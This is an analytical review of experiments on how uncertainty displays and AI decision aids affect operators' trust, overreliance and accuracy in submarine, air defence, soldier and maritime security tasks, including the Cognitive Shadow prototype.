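In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013) asked 15 US submarine officers to decide when they knew a contact's position well enough to hit it with a torpedo. Each officer worked through one scenario with a table of the most likely solutions and another with the possible solutions drawn on a map and in plots. All taught at the Navy's submarine school. The seven who taught relevant skills, such as tactics, counted as experts, and the eight who taught other subjects, such as navigation, counted as non-experts.

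The officers hit the target 80% of the time with the drawn solutions and 62% of the time with the table. The experts hit it 84% of the time overall, and the display made no difference to them. The non-experts hit it 75% of the time with the drawings and 54% of the time overall, which implies a rate of only about a third with the table. Kirschenbaum and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced mental effort. When the officers thought aloud, 31% of their remarks with the table went beyond what they could read from the screen, such as a guess that the contact was closer than the system had calculated, compared with 27% with the drawings.

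The paper reports the gap between 80% and 62% as significant, but with 15 attempts per display, it amounts to about three hits and could easily be due to chance. The paper's totals of 27 hits and 10 misses also add up to 37 attempts, but 15 officers with two scenarios each would have made 30. The officers with drawings had more information as well as a different format, because the plots graded every possible solution and the table listed only the most likely ones.

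Still, the result fits an earlier experiment that Kirschenbaum and colleagues cite, in which people made more accurate decisions with an ellipse around the contact's possible positions than with a text description. They argue that a display should show uncertainty in the same form as the question, so a question about place calls for an area on the map. When Mahan and colleagues (1998) asked people to judge when a ship would reach a pier, animation worked better than a spatial display or numbers under the most difficult conditions. This is an exception to the general finding against animation, and it would apply to an operator estimating when a ship will reach a cable.

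Misses in this task are partly a sign of overtrust, because an officer who fires too early has trusted an uncertain solution too much. But officers could also miss by waiting too long. Every display showed uncertainty in some form, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would have fired earlier if they had seen a single position with no uncertainty marked. The experiment also included only one contact. Kirschenbaum and colleagues point out that several areas of uncertainty could overlap and clutter the screen in crowded water.

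Experience also affects how people respond to uncertainty. Chung and Wark describe an experiment by St. John and colleagues (2000) in which uncertainty about an enemy's position and strength did not change how long experienced participants took to decide, but made inexperienced ones more likely to wait. A new watchkeeper who sees a large ring around a silent ship might do the same. Waiting is sensible if another radar sweep is due in two minutes, but not if the ship could reach a pipeline before the next update. The display could help by showing the time of the next expected update beside the ring.

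### From uncertain data to a hostile identity

In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), Riveiro, Helldin, Falkman and Lebram tested 22 experienced air traffic operators in an air defence scenario with 119 targets. The operators had a few minutes to identify targets from imperfect sensor data and decide which deserved priority.

One group saw three signs of uncertainty. A semi-transparent filled circle showed where a target might be, the thickness of a line showed how accurate a measurement such as altitude was, and a number between 0 and 1 gave the quality of the whole track. The other group used the same prototype without these signs.

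Operators who saw the uncertainty identified more targets as hostile or suspect and gave targets higher priorities. They needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, took no longer and did not report a higher workload. But the groups did not differ significantly in correct detections, misses, false alarms or stated confidence.

Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake and they see uncertainty. That may be a reasonable policy in air defence, but each extra "hostile" or "suspect" label is either a threat that the operator would otherwise have missed or a false alarm. The study split 22 operators into two groups, so it could have missed a modest rise in detected threats or false alarms.

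Uncertainty marks could create a lot of extra work at sea. If they led operators to treat another 2% of the 1,980 harmless vessels in the earlier example as suspect, that would add about 40 checks a month, which would take nearly seven hours at ten minutes each. Most of the extra checks would probably fall on fishing boats and yachts without AIS. An agency might accept this if it worries most about unflagged boats, but it should compare the extra work with the number of extra threats found.

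The unchanged average confidence is hard to interpret. Well-calibrated operators should become less sure about poorly tracked targets and surer about well-tracked ones, and those changes could cancel out in the average. The average would also stay the same if operators ignored the marks when judging how sure they were. To tell which happened, researchers would have to compare confidence on well-tracked targets with confidence on poorly tracked ones.

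The symbols showed uncertainty only in position, measurements and track quality. None showed how likely a target was to be hostile, so the operators had no automated verdict to overtrust and had to work out for themselves what an uncertain altitude meant for the target's identity.

### Uncertain identity: soldiers with a sighting aid

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) did give people a verdict in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. Thirty-six active-duty US soldiers took part in a virtual reality simulation, and the analysis covers 29 of them. In each trial, a figure in uniform walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away. The participant decided from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian. The camouflage was either entirely one side's pattern or a blend of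 both.

A simulated sighting aid drew a box around the figure. In one block of trials, soldiers saw only the box. In the other two, the box also carried a threat estimate from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy), shown as either a horizontal bar or a row of ten dots. At 75, the bar was three quarters full, while the row had eight filled dots because the software rounded to the nearest ten. The estimate changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached, so soldiers could see the uncertainty partly from how much the display flickered.

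In an earlier study the team cites, people rated fuzziness as the most intuitive of six signs of uncertainty and transparency as the least. But the team kept the estimate outside the box because fading or blurring the box would have made the aid harder to see.

When the camouflage was unmixed, soldiers by default called someone an enemy only when they were fairly sure. They answered "enemy" in just 34% of these trials. Gardony and colleagues attribute this rule to military training in avoiding friendly fire. The rule also shows in the errors when such a figure started at 50 metres and had only a box, where 10% of "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 34% of "friendly" answers. The bar and the dots did not remove this difference at that distance.

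At 75 metres, both the dots and the bar narrowed the gap in error rates between "enemy" and "friendly" answers. With the box alone, 18% of "enemy" answers and 38% of "friendly" answers were wrong. With the dots, the figures were 33% and 37%, and with the bar the two rates did not differ. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers relied on their own eyes when they could see well and trusted the aid more when they could not. They had expected the dots to work best because people can count them, but neither display clearly reduced errors overall.

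For overtrust, the errors matter more than the disappearance of the rule. With the dots, "friendly" answers to distant figures were about as accurate as with the box alone, but "enemy" answers were nearly twice as likely to be wrong. The dots seem to have made soldiers less cautious without making them more accurate. However, the plausible ranges for "enemy" errors are wide and overlap (6% to 34% with the box alone, 20% to 47% with the dots), so the true rise could be small or absent.

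Timing may explain part of it. Soldiers could see their score on the screen, and any trial had a small chance of ending early, to encourage quick decisions. They decided in 3.3 seconds on average, when a figure that began 75 metres away was still distant and the estimate was near its least reliable. A maritime security operator usually has longer. Software that tracks an approaching boat could wait until its estimate is steady before displaying it, or show how long the estimate has been steady.

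The experiment also had no condition in which the aid gave a firm verdict, such as a red box meaning "enemy". It compared uncertain advice with no advice, so it does not show whether displaying uncertainty reduced soldiers' reliance on the aid compared with a firm verdict. Buyers of maritime software need that comparison because most products already give some kind of verdict.

Participants in both studies shifted towards "hostile", but probably for different reasons. The air defence operators saw that their data were poor and chose the answer they considered safer. The soldiers had advice and gave up the answer that their training had made the safer one. An operator watching coastal traffic also has a default, which is that a vessel is harmless until something suggests otherwise. This is a good default at a 1% base rate, but a flickering "65% suspect" label beside every small boat might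 weaken it.

### Putting reliability into the symbol

A Canadian research programme studied aids that help a soldier identify whether the person in their sights is a friend. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the person's identity remains unknown.

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three experiments on how the reliability of an identification aid affected people's trust in it and use of it. Their trust did not always match the aid's reliability, but it guided how they used the aid. In the third experiment, people became better at telling targets apart when a graphic degraded to show the aid's reliability. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its answer with its reliability than when it showed the two separately. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson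 published work from the same programme in 2011.

A maritime display could show uncertainty in the threat symbol itself by breaking up the outline of a "suspect" symbol as the classifier becomes less reliable. An alternative would be to keep the red symbol crisp and show reliability on a separate gauge in a corner of the screen. An operator in a hurry can act on the crisp symbol without looking at the gauge, but cannot read the broken symbol without noticing that something is wrong.

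Chung and Wark describe experiments by Finger and Bisantz (2002) that showed radar contacts using a series of 13 icons, which blended from a friendly sign into a hostile one and were degraded in between. Participants could understand the different levels of uncertainty. They made significantly better decisions with the degraded icon alone than with the icon and a written probability, or with the probability without the degraded icon.

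Chung and Wark suggest information overload as the cause. They also cite work by Omodei and colleagues (2005), in which people with more detailed information made worse decisions but thought they had done better. If watch staff react the same way, their praise for a detailed display would be poor evidence that it works.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways of showing, on a military map, how sure an AI system was about a target's identity. In one, a label beside the target gave the probabilities. In the other, users had to hover the cursor over a dot to read them. The label gave users the best awareness of the situation, partly because they could read all the probabilities without hovering. This seems to favour text, but the sample was small and the label was compared with hidden text, not with a degraded icon, so the result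 does not contradict Finger and Bisantz.

Operators using a vessel display would probably hover only over ships that look suspicious, so they would never learn that a harmless-looking boat has hardly any data behind it. A degraded symbol would show this at a glance but, like a verbal confidence label, it cannot distinguish 60% from 70%. A designer could put the degraded symbol on the chart and the exact figure in the panel that opens when the operator selects the vessel. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

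### Uncertain intent: where a ship will go next

No sensor measures intent, so designers usually draw a forecast of movement instead. In another experiment that Chung and Wark describe, St. John and colleagues (2000) showed marines a ground battle with one of two kinds of forecast, or with none. One kind was a blob enclosing the area where the enemy would probably be in six hours. The other used arrows to mark the enemy's expected movement after two, four and six hours. The marines remembered the direction and distance of the enemy's future position better with either forecast than when they had to work it out themselves.

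A marine can remember a forecast well and still misjudge it. If the forecast is wrong, remembering it clearly may make the marine slower to notice that the enemy has gone elsewhere. The comparison display had no forecast, so the benefit may have come from having a forecast rather than from seeing its uncertainty.

The choice between a blob and an arrow could matter more for overtrust than it did for memory. Suppose a tanker may be heading for an anchorage or for a cable just beyond it. If the display shows a single arrow to the cable, an operator may start to interpret every small turn as part of a plan to go there. Two arrows, or a blob that covers both places, would also show the innocent explanation, that the tanker is going to anchor.

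Even an accurate forecast shows what a ship could do better than it shows what the crew intends. A ship heading to port can cross the same cable as a ship whose crew plans to drag an anchor over it, and their arrows look identical until one of them slows down. To convey uncertainty about intent, a display would have to show how the ship's track fits each explanation. For example, its speed might fit waiting for a berth, but its position might be outside the usual waiting area. The display would need words to explain this, and operators would need time to read them.

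## An assistant that classifies vessels alongside the operator

Cognitive Shadow, a prototype from the defence company Thales and Canadian universities, predicts what the operator would normally decide, whereas the aids in the earlier experiments work out an answer from data about the vessel. The prototype records an operator's decisions with the information on the screen at the time, finds the pattern that links them, and uses it to predict the next decision. If it learns the pattern well, it can detect when a tired operator departs from their usual decisions. But if those usual decisions are wrong, its predictions will repeat the mistake.

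### A model of the operator's judgement

In *Cognitive shadow*, Lafond, Tremblay and Banbury (2013) illustrated the method with a maritime threat classification task. They used a decision tree, a series of questions that an algorithm builds from past decisions. A small tree for one operator might check whether a vessel's AIS is off, then whether the vessel is near a cable, and then give a threat level. They expected operators to trust the tool because it is built from the operators' own judgements.

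A model that copies an operator's judgement can help that operator because the model is consistent. Suppose an operator sees the same combination of features 100 times and calls the vessel suspect 80 times and, through haste or misreading, uncertain 20 times. The model predicts "suspect" every time, so it can flag the 20 "uncertain" decisions for the operator to check.

Forecasters call this technique judgmental bootstrapping. Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001) reviews 11 comparisons between such models and unaided experts. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. The comparisons came from fields very different from vessel traffic, such as personnel selection and finance. But Armstrong considers the method useful where data on past outcomes are scarce or poor. This applies to a coast guard, which has thousands of its operators' decisions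 on record but very few confirmed saboteurs.

### Advice before or after the decision

Cognitive Shadow has two modes. In recommendation mode, the operator sees the prediction before deciding. In shadowing mode, the operator decides first, and the system displays a message only if the decision differs from its prediction.

In *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System*, Lafond, Labonté and colleagues (2020) tested both modes in a simulation where people judged the threat posed by aircraft. People in recommendation mode did no better than people without support. Shadowing mode made both the people and the model more accurate, and the benefit lasted when the researchers unexpectedly removed the tool. Neither mode affected workload. People trusted shadowing mode less at first, but the difference soon faded. Marois and colleagues, from the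 same group, also wrote about the effects of two support modes in a 2023 journal article.

The lower initial trust is understandable, because operators can't see when the system agrees with them if it appears only when it disagrees. An agency that used a questionnaire after the first hour to choose between the modes might have picked the one that didn't help.

Giving advice after the operator decides might limit automation bias because the operator has to look at the evidence to make a decision. When the advice comes first, the operator can accept it without opening the vessel's details, or open them mainly to find support for it. In recommendation mode, the operator's decisions also partly reflect the model's advice, so the model learns less about the operator from them. This may be why the model became more accurate in shadowing mode. The lack of benefit from recommendations could mean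 that people followed wrong ones or that they ignored good ones.

The lasting benefit contrasts with the hostile-ship experiment, where accuracy fell below its starting level after the highlight was removed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it, and that the bias spread to ambiguous cases.

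Recording a person's decision before showing the AI's advice also makes overreliance easier to measure, as in the experiment with alerts about drone networks. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), however, nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI if the two agreed from the start. When the advice comes first, the log contains only the final decision, so this problem affects every case.

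Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, give an idea of how often people accept an objection. They asked 44 students and employees of Université Laval whether an aircraft should avoid bad weather by staying on course or taking one of three diversions. Cognitive Shadow trained on 150 cases from each person. In 20 new cases, participants received an objection whenever its prediction differed from their first choice. Half the participants had a model trained only on their ordinary choices. Their first choices matched its predictions in 72% of cases and their final choices in 86%, so they accepted about half of the objections. The other half had a model trained partly on cases they had edited. It predicted only 59% of their first choices, and they accepted about a third of the objections.

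People may therefore resist more when the model fits their judgments less well. But the task had no correct answer, because participants decided for themselves how much each factor mattered. They probably made some changes to correct a slip and others out of deference. A 72% match would also mean eight or nine objections for every 30 vessels, which is a lot for a busy watch.

### Sorting 30 vessels without help

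Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, built a maritime simulation to test Cognitive Shadow. Despite the paper's title, participants received no advice from an AI system, so all the reported errors are their own. The results serve as a baseline for later phases.

The team recruited 39 people at Université Laval and dropped four with unusually low results, which slightly raised the averages. Of the remaining 35, 89% were students. In each 12-minute scenario, participants sorted 30 vessels by counting how many of seven features were suspicious. The features included whether AIS was on and whether there was military intelligence about the vessel, and the screen marked each suspicious feature with a red square. Up to two red squares meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect.

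Participants could see these rules during a practice scenario but had to remember them in the three main ones. The features changed a third and two thirds of the way through. Someone who wanted to check all 30 vessels at the start and after each change had an average of eight seconds per check.

| | After an attack | Enemy blockade | Infiltration during a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels sorted correctly | 80% | 77% | 85% |
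| Friendly vessels recognised | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Suspect vessels recognised | 71% | 60% | 75% |
| "Suspect" answers that were right | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| "Friendly" answers that were right | 74% | 75% | 79% |

Participants' mean accuracy was 80.8%. In most errors, they rated a vessel one category too low, calling a suspect vessel uncertain or an uncertain vessel friendly. They rarely confused suspect vessels with friendly ones. A supervisor could therefore trust their "suspect" answers, but between a fifth and a quarter of the vessels they called friendly belonged in a higher category.

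Schulze and colleagues interpret this as a cautious strategy to avoid overstating a threat. The counting rule could also explain it, because people's counts will be too low if they overlook a red square or fail to revisit a vessel after it has gained one. An agency could change its instructions if people are reluctant to call a vessel suspect, but people who miss squares need a reminder to look again. The team also recorded how long people took to notice changes in a vessel's status, for use in the later phases, and those times could help show which explanation is right.

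Participants also had a weak grasp of the overall picture. They correctly answered 59% to 67% of the true-or-false questions about each main scenario, when guessing would give about 50%, and were somewhat overconfident in their answers. They had no assistant and had to inspect each vessel themselves. Advice that lets people skip the inspection could leave them knowing even less.

The published rates imply that roughly a third of the vessels fell into each category. On most coasts suspects are far rarer, so leaning towards "friendly" would usually be right. The rule is also much simpler than real work. A short program could count seven squares without error, whereas coast guards have no such rule for predicting which ship will damage a cable. The rule is simple so that the researchers have a correct answer to score against, which the weather task lacked.

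### One vessel with five suspicious features

A vessel with five red squares is suspect under the rule, but an operator who overlooks one of them will classify the vessel as uncertain. The table shows this vessel in both modes, first when the assistant is right and then when it is wrong.

| Operator's own count | Assistant's prediction | Prediction shown first | Prediction shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
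| Four | Suspect (right) | The operator probably accepts "suspect" | A message appears, and a recount finds the fifth square |
| Five | Suspect (right) | The operator agrees, perhaps without counting | No message |
| Five | Uncertain (wrong) | The operator may accept "uncertain" without counting | A message appears, and the operator has to stand by a correct answer |
| Four | Uncertain (wrong) | The operator agrees | No message, and the error stands |

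When the assistant is right, both modes usually lead to the correct answer. An operator who sees the prediction first can therefore stop counting for weeks without ill effect, but the habit leads to errors when the assistant is wrong. In shadowing mode, the operator has already counted five squares when the wrong prediction appears, and so has a reason to reject it, though the weather experiment suggests that people often defer anyway.

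Neither mode corrects the error in the last row, and shadowing mode may make the operator more confident in it. After months of seeing a message for most slips, an operator could easily take the absence of one as a second opinion in favour of "uncertain". The assistant learned from the operator's own decisions, so its agreement adds little evidence. The screen should distinguish "prediction matches" from "no prediction", since the absence of a message could mean either.

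The timing of advice also matters when a vessel changes after the operator has classified it. Suppose a vessel has four red squares when the operator correctly classifies it as uncertain, and gains a fifth a minute later. Advice that appears only when the operator selects a vessel will not help unless the operator selects that vessel again. A system that kept comparing its predictions with the operator's existing classifications could display a message as soon as the fifth square appeared.

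### Learning the operator's bias

A model of the operator corrects occasional slips but copies regular mistakes. In an invented example, an operator sees 30 suspect vessels, ten each with five, six and seven red squares. The operator recognises four of the first group, six of the second and eight of the third. That is 18 out of 30, or 60%, the same rate as in the blockade scenario. The model learns the operator's most common answer for each count, so it predicts "suspect" for six or seven squares and "uncertain" for five. It would get 20 of the 30 right, two more than the operator, but miss all ten vessels with five squares.

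In shadowing mode, this model would display an objection to six of the operator's 12 misses, all six on vessels with six or seven squares, and nothing for the other six. It would also display an objection to the four correct answers on vessels with five squares. An operator who accepted half of the objections in each group would correct three misses and lose two correct answers, recognising 19 suspects instead of 18. An operator who recounted the squares after every objection would recognise 24.

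Most of the possible benefit therefore depends on whether the message leads to a recount. "You would normally call this vessel uncertain" encourages the operator to return to their usual classification. "Check the count of red squares" doesn't suggest an answer, so it would work equally well when the assistant is wrong. The simulation could easily be extended to compare the two wordings.

Training one model on several operators' decisions removes some individual differences. Salvan and colleagues (2022), in an extended abstract for a conference on cognitive aircraft systems, pooled 50 decisions from each of four pilots and used the majority's response as the correct answer. If one pilot is unusually slow to see danger, the other three outvote that pilot. But in the vessel task, the group's averages leaned towards lower threat levels in all the scenarios. A pooled model could easily learn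 that shared tendency, and a test against the majority's answers would then count the mistake as correct.

The system also updates its model from the operator's feedback, which can reinforce the model's errors. This happens if an operator accepts a wrong objection from the system and the system stores the final answer as the operator's judgement. Developers could avoid that by training the model only on decisions that operators made before seeing any advice. They could also include practice vessels whose true category is known.

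One way to expose a bias is to ask operators at what point they would change their classification. Ramon Alaman and colleagues had participants name their second-best option and then change one factor until they preferred it. An operator might similarly change one feature of a suspect vessel until "uncertain" seemed right. If operators already choose "uncertain" at five squares, a supervisor can see the problem before the model learns it. In the weather task, the edited cases did not improve the model's predictions overall. Cases with small changes were more useful because they were closer to the point where the participant's choice would switch, but most participants found them hard to produce.

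### Estimating when the assistant is wrong

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, describe an AI system's metacognition as its ability to assess how reliable its own decisions are and to regulate them. Cognitive Shadow does this with a second model, a meta-model, which learns in which situations the first model tends to be right and estimates the reliability of each prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assistant has been right about 95% of vessels with AIS on and 60% of those with AIS off, the meta-model would give predictions about the first group 0.95 and predictions about the second 0.60. Because the meta-model learns from a record of errors, it could catch cases where the first model seems certain but is often wrong.

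If developers build that record by scoring the assistant against the operator's decisions, the meta-model estimates how often the two agree, which can differ greatly from how often the assistant is right. In the example of 30 suspects, the operator labelled six of the ten vessels with five squares as "uncertain". The assistant's "uncertain" label would therefore get a reliability of 0.6, although it was wrong all ten times. If the operator had made the same mistake every time, the estimate would rise to 1.0. Researchers can avoid this in the simulation because they know the true category of every vessel. A coast guard would have to use confirmed cases, and it has few of them.

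A misleading estimate would do more damage if the assistant acted on it. Schulze and colleagues describe setting a threshold above which the assistant decides alone, with less automation for cases below it. With the estimate at 1.0, the assistant would classify every vessel with five squares as uncertain without asking anyone. Even with accurate estimates, if it classified 1,000 vessels alone at an average reliability of 0.97, about 30 would be wrong and no operator would have looked at them. An agency might allow this for routine traffic but should check a random sample. It could also set a stricter threshold for "friendly" than for "suspect", because nobody is likely to discover a wrong "friendly" classification.

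The team plans to test the reliability estimate in two steps. In the second phase, Cognitive Shadow will recommend a category as soon as the participant selects a vessel, and in the third it will add a confidence value. Both phases give advice before the participant decides, which brought no benefit in the aircraft experiment. The plan has no shadowing phase, in which advice comes after the decision, so it will not show whether that works better for vessels. The team will measure workload, confidence and awareness as in the baseline, and give a trust questionnaire after each scenario.

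The team does not appear to have published results from either phase by October 2026. Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* (2026) describes the research as ongoing, with Canada's defence research agency as a partner. In it, Daniel Lafond of Thales says the system should warn operators when it tends to be less reliable, so that they don't rely on it too much. Heather Neyedli, who leads the programme, says her team almost never works directly with military experts, who are hard to reach and may not be free to discuss their work. The team therefore recreates their tasks for ordinary participants, and the defence agency can check the findings with operational staff. That check will matter for a tool that learns from its users, since students who have just learned a counting rule may have different habits from a watch officer with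 ten years' experience.

In *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues reviewed 192 articles published up to January 2026 and concluded that the field does not yet have fully workable measures of trust calibration or of people's awareness of their own judgement. In the vessel task, though, researchers can test overreliance directly by comparing how often people call a vessel with five red squares "uncertain" when the assistant recommends that label and when they have no advice.

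## Mariners and traffic operators with decision aids

Professional mariners and traffic operators have tried several decision aids in simulators, but these aids were for collision avoidance and traffic monitoring, not for detecting hostile intent. Two crews avoiding a collision share the goal of passing safely and follow the same international rules, while a maritime security operator may be watching a crew that wants to mislead the operator. The studies are therefore a better guide to how professionals divide their attention between an aid and other evidence than to how often they would judge a threat correctly.

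### When ships share their planned routes

A ship's electronic chart normally shows where nearby ships are and how they are moving. A route-exchange function adds where they plan to go. It receives the next seven turning points of another ship's route over AIS and draws them on the chart. A second layer uses both ships' routes and their AIS speeds to predict where they will meet. If a ship leaves its planned route and the crew doesn't update the route, both displays are wrong.

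The International Chamber of Shipping, a trade body for shipowners, worried that navigators would judge the risk of collision from these routes instead of from radar and the view out of the window. In response, *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2020) tested the function with 24 experienced navigators in ship-bridge simulators at Gothenburg and Southampton. Three navigators at a time, each in charge of one ship, worked through six half-hour scenarios in daylight and calm weather. Each scenario ran four times with the function and four times without it.

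| | Without shared routes | With shared routes |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the collision rules | 2 | 11 |
| – in meeting and overtaking scenarios | 0 | 3 |
| – in crossing scenarios | 2 | 8 |
| Average distance when navigators took action | 3.6 nautical miles | 4.1 nautical miles |
| Average closest approach after the action | 0.9 nautical miles | 1.1 nautical miles |

The navigators liked the function. Seventeen of the 24 considered the shared routes trustworthy most of the time or always, and in 48 of 71 questionnaires they reported basing a decision on the routes. But 14 rated the risk of overreliance as high or extremely high, and 17 expected navigators to shift their attention from radar and the window towards the chart. Knowing the risk evidently did not stop them from using the routes to make decisions.

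Overreliance could explain the extra breaches. A navigator who looks mainly at the planned routes may steer for a gap between them and pay less attention to which ship has to give way. But the breaches do not prove overreliance, because correct information could also have led to them. In the Dover Strait scenario, the display could indicate that all three ships would pass safely if they kept to their routes and speeds, although doing so might break the rules. A navigator who carried on would have broken a rule while relying on an accurate prediction rather than a wrong one.

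Some of the breaches may have been exceptions that the two ships had agreed on by radio. Aylward and colleagues counted any action against the rules within 3.5 nautical miles and 12 minutes of the closest approach, even if the ships had agreed on it. Seeing each other's routes may have made such agreements easier to reach. The researchers recorded the radio traffic but did not analyse it, so they could not tell an agreed exception from an assumption about what the other ship would do.

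Chance may also have contributed. If breaches were independent and equally likely with and without the function, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur about 2% of the time. But one navigator could break the rules several times, and the three ships in a run reacted to each other, so the true figure is probably higher. Aylward and colleagues had too little data for a statistical test and warn readers to treat the numbers cautiously.

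None of the breaches led to a collision, and the ships were slightly farther apart on average with the function. The breaches could still be dangerous, because crews use the rules to predict what other ships will do, and a crew without the function would not know why another ship was breaking the rules.

Unlike many display studies, this experiment included an unaided comparison. However, it did not test a case where the display was wrong, since none of the six scenarios included a ship that deliberately left its broadcast route. Adding one would show whether navigators with the function notice the change on radar later than navigators without it.

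The main difficulty for a security watch is that the crew chooses which route to broadcast. A smuggler could broadcast a route to an ordinary port, and an operator who took it as evidence of intent would have less reason to look at the ship. Aylward and colleagues recommend making it more obvious when a ship is not following its route. This would also help a security operator, as long as the system does not add a reassuring mark to ships that keep to their routes.

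### Advice that follows the rules of the road

In *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*, Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020) tested an aid that recommends a manoeuvre, whereas route exchange leaves that choice to the navigator. Their abstract does not identify the participants, so the results should not count as evidence about professional mariners. Wickens also worked on the hostile-ship experiments, which used paid volunteers with no naval experience.

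In the first of two experiments, the aid recommended whichever turn would leave the most distance from a hazard ship. In the second, it also factored in efficiency and the rules of the road. Participants relied on the aid heavily but not completely in both experiments. They were more willing to follow a recommendation that agreed with the rules, even when it reduced the distance between the ships, and this was particularly clear in the second experiment. Participants' trust ratings did not match their dependence on the aid, as in the drone experiment by Du and colleagues.

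Suppose two ships meet head-on. The rules require each to turn right, which would leave 0.9 miles between them, while a left turn by one ship would leave 1.2 miles. A person who knows the rule may refuse to turn left when an aid recommends it based only on distance. If the aid includes the rule and recommends turning right, the person accepts the smaller distance. Turning right is sensible because the other ship will probably do the same, but the result also suggests that people accept advice more readily when it matches a simple category they already know.

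Vessel flags often contain such categories. "Inside a prohibited zone" or "AIS off near cable" sounds like a broken rule, while a score of 62 does not, so operators may act on a rule-based flag more readily than on a score supported by equally good evidence. An agency could test this by showing two groups of operators the same track with the same likelihood of a threat, flagged by a rule for one group and by a score for the other.

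### Fewer close encounters in service

Field data avoid the artificial conditions of a simulator, but they make overreliance harder to see. A study by Orca AI and the marine insurer NorthStandard showed fewer close encounters with Orca AI's bridge aid in the North and Baltic Seas and in Asian waters. MarineLink's *Study From Orca AI, NorthStandard Highlights Role of AI on Navigational Safety* (2026) describes 139 vessels that sailed more than 10.8 million nautical miles. Severe close encounters fell by 52% over 12 months.

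The study compared the first three months after installation with months 10 to 12, so crews had the aid in both periods. The fall may mean that crews learned to use the aid well, but this comparison cannot measure how much safer they were than before installation. Learning to use the new equipment may also have distracted crews in the first months, which would have made the later improvement look larger.

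A fall in total severe encounters could also hide a rise in those involving vessels that the aid misses. In a hypothetical fleet, severe encounters drop from 100 to 48, while those with vessels the aid missed rise from 5 to 10. The total falls by 52%, but crews have become twice as likely to get too close to a vessel that the aid misses. The company and the insurer would have to report these encounters separately to find such errors of omission.

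### Asking mariners about an assistant that is always right

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of current and former students of the Antwerp Maritime Academy, conducted between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 of the 62 who gave their experience had spent more than six years at sea.

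Participants saw still images of two traffic situations as they developed. The first was a simple encounter, and the second added four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. For each situation, they first described what they saw and what they would do. They then saw the images again with a decision from a "maritime assistant" and the importance it gave to speed and rudder. The researchers had prepared these outputs themselves, and all were correct.

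Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two situations. Jirak and colleagues report a p-value of 0.936 for the comparison, but they give the same number for the trust questionnaire's reliability in the second situation, so one of the two may be a copying error. On a five-point scale, the median answer was 2 for statements that the assistant was suspicious or unreliable and 3 for statements that it was dependable. Respondents neither distrusted the assistant nor were convinced by it. Trust did not differ significantly by age or time at sea.

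Stable trust ratings do not show that trust was well calibrated, because the assistant was right every time in both situations and its performance gave respondents no reason to change their ratings. Measuring calibration would have required varying the assistant's reliability and checking whether trust changed with it.

An assistant that is always right also cannot reveal automation bias. Suppose one officer checks all eight images and another accepts every answer from the assistant without looking. Both get eight right. If the assistant were wrong about two images, the first officer could still get eight right, but the second would get six.

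Respondents mostly disagreed that they had changed their intended action after seeing the assistant. This is weak evidence of independence, because their own decisions were generally already correct and the assistant gave them little reason to change. Participants already recorded their own decision first, so with a small change the survey could measure deference: researchers could make some of the assistant's answers wrong and ask for a second decision. The planned European experiment with one deliberately flawed decision in a bridge simulator would supply part of this evidence.

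In the open answers, one mariner feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Others mentioned failed sensors and false or jammed satellite positions, which could lead even an assistant that applies the rules perfectly to give wrong advice. Some also saw advantages, such as giving young officers confidence, though wrong advice would probably give them confidence too.

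These answers are predictions, often about less experienced colleagues, so they don't measure how often an officer stops thinking. They are useful for choosing what to test, and they suggest including junior officers and faulty position data. The people who completed the survey may also have had stronger views than the 100 who opened it and left.

### Traffic operators ashore

Of the jobs in these studies, vessel traffic service work most resembles a security watch. Operators sit ashore, follow many ships on several screens and use the radio to warn crews about traffic, shallow water and other dangers. Two Swedish projects presented their ideas to working staff, unlike the developers of PortGuard-AIS, who tested their alerts without operators.

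The AUTOMON project studied stretches of coast that nobody actively monitors. Traffic services cover only about 10% of Sweden's 3,218 kilometres of coastline. *Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) starts with 759 incidents reported between 2016 and 2019 and excludes those in which a warning from shore was unlikely to help, such as equipment failures. Of the remaining 35 groundings and 5 collisions, only four had been investigated in enough detail to study what an operator could have known beforehand.

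In workshops, traffic operators said they spot problems by comparing a ship's course and speed with what is normal for its size and type, and by listening to the radio. They treat a slow or unclear answer, or a crew's failure to repeat a message back, as a warning sign. An aid that analyses only tracks misses these radio signs, so an operator who waits for its alert may overlook a problem already evident over the radio.

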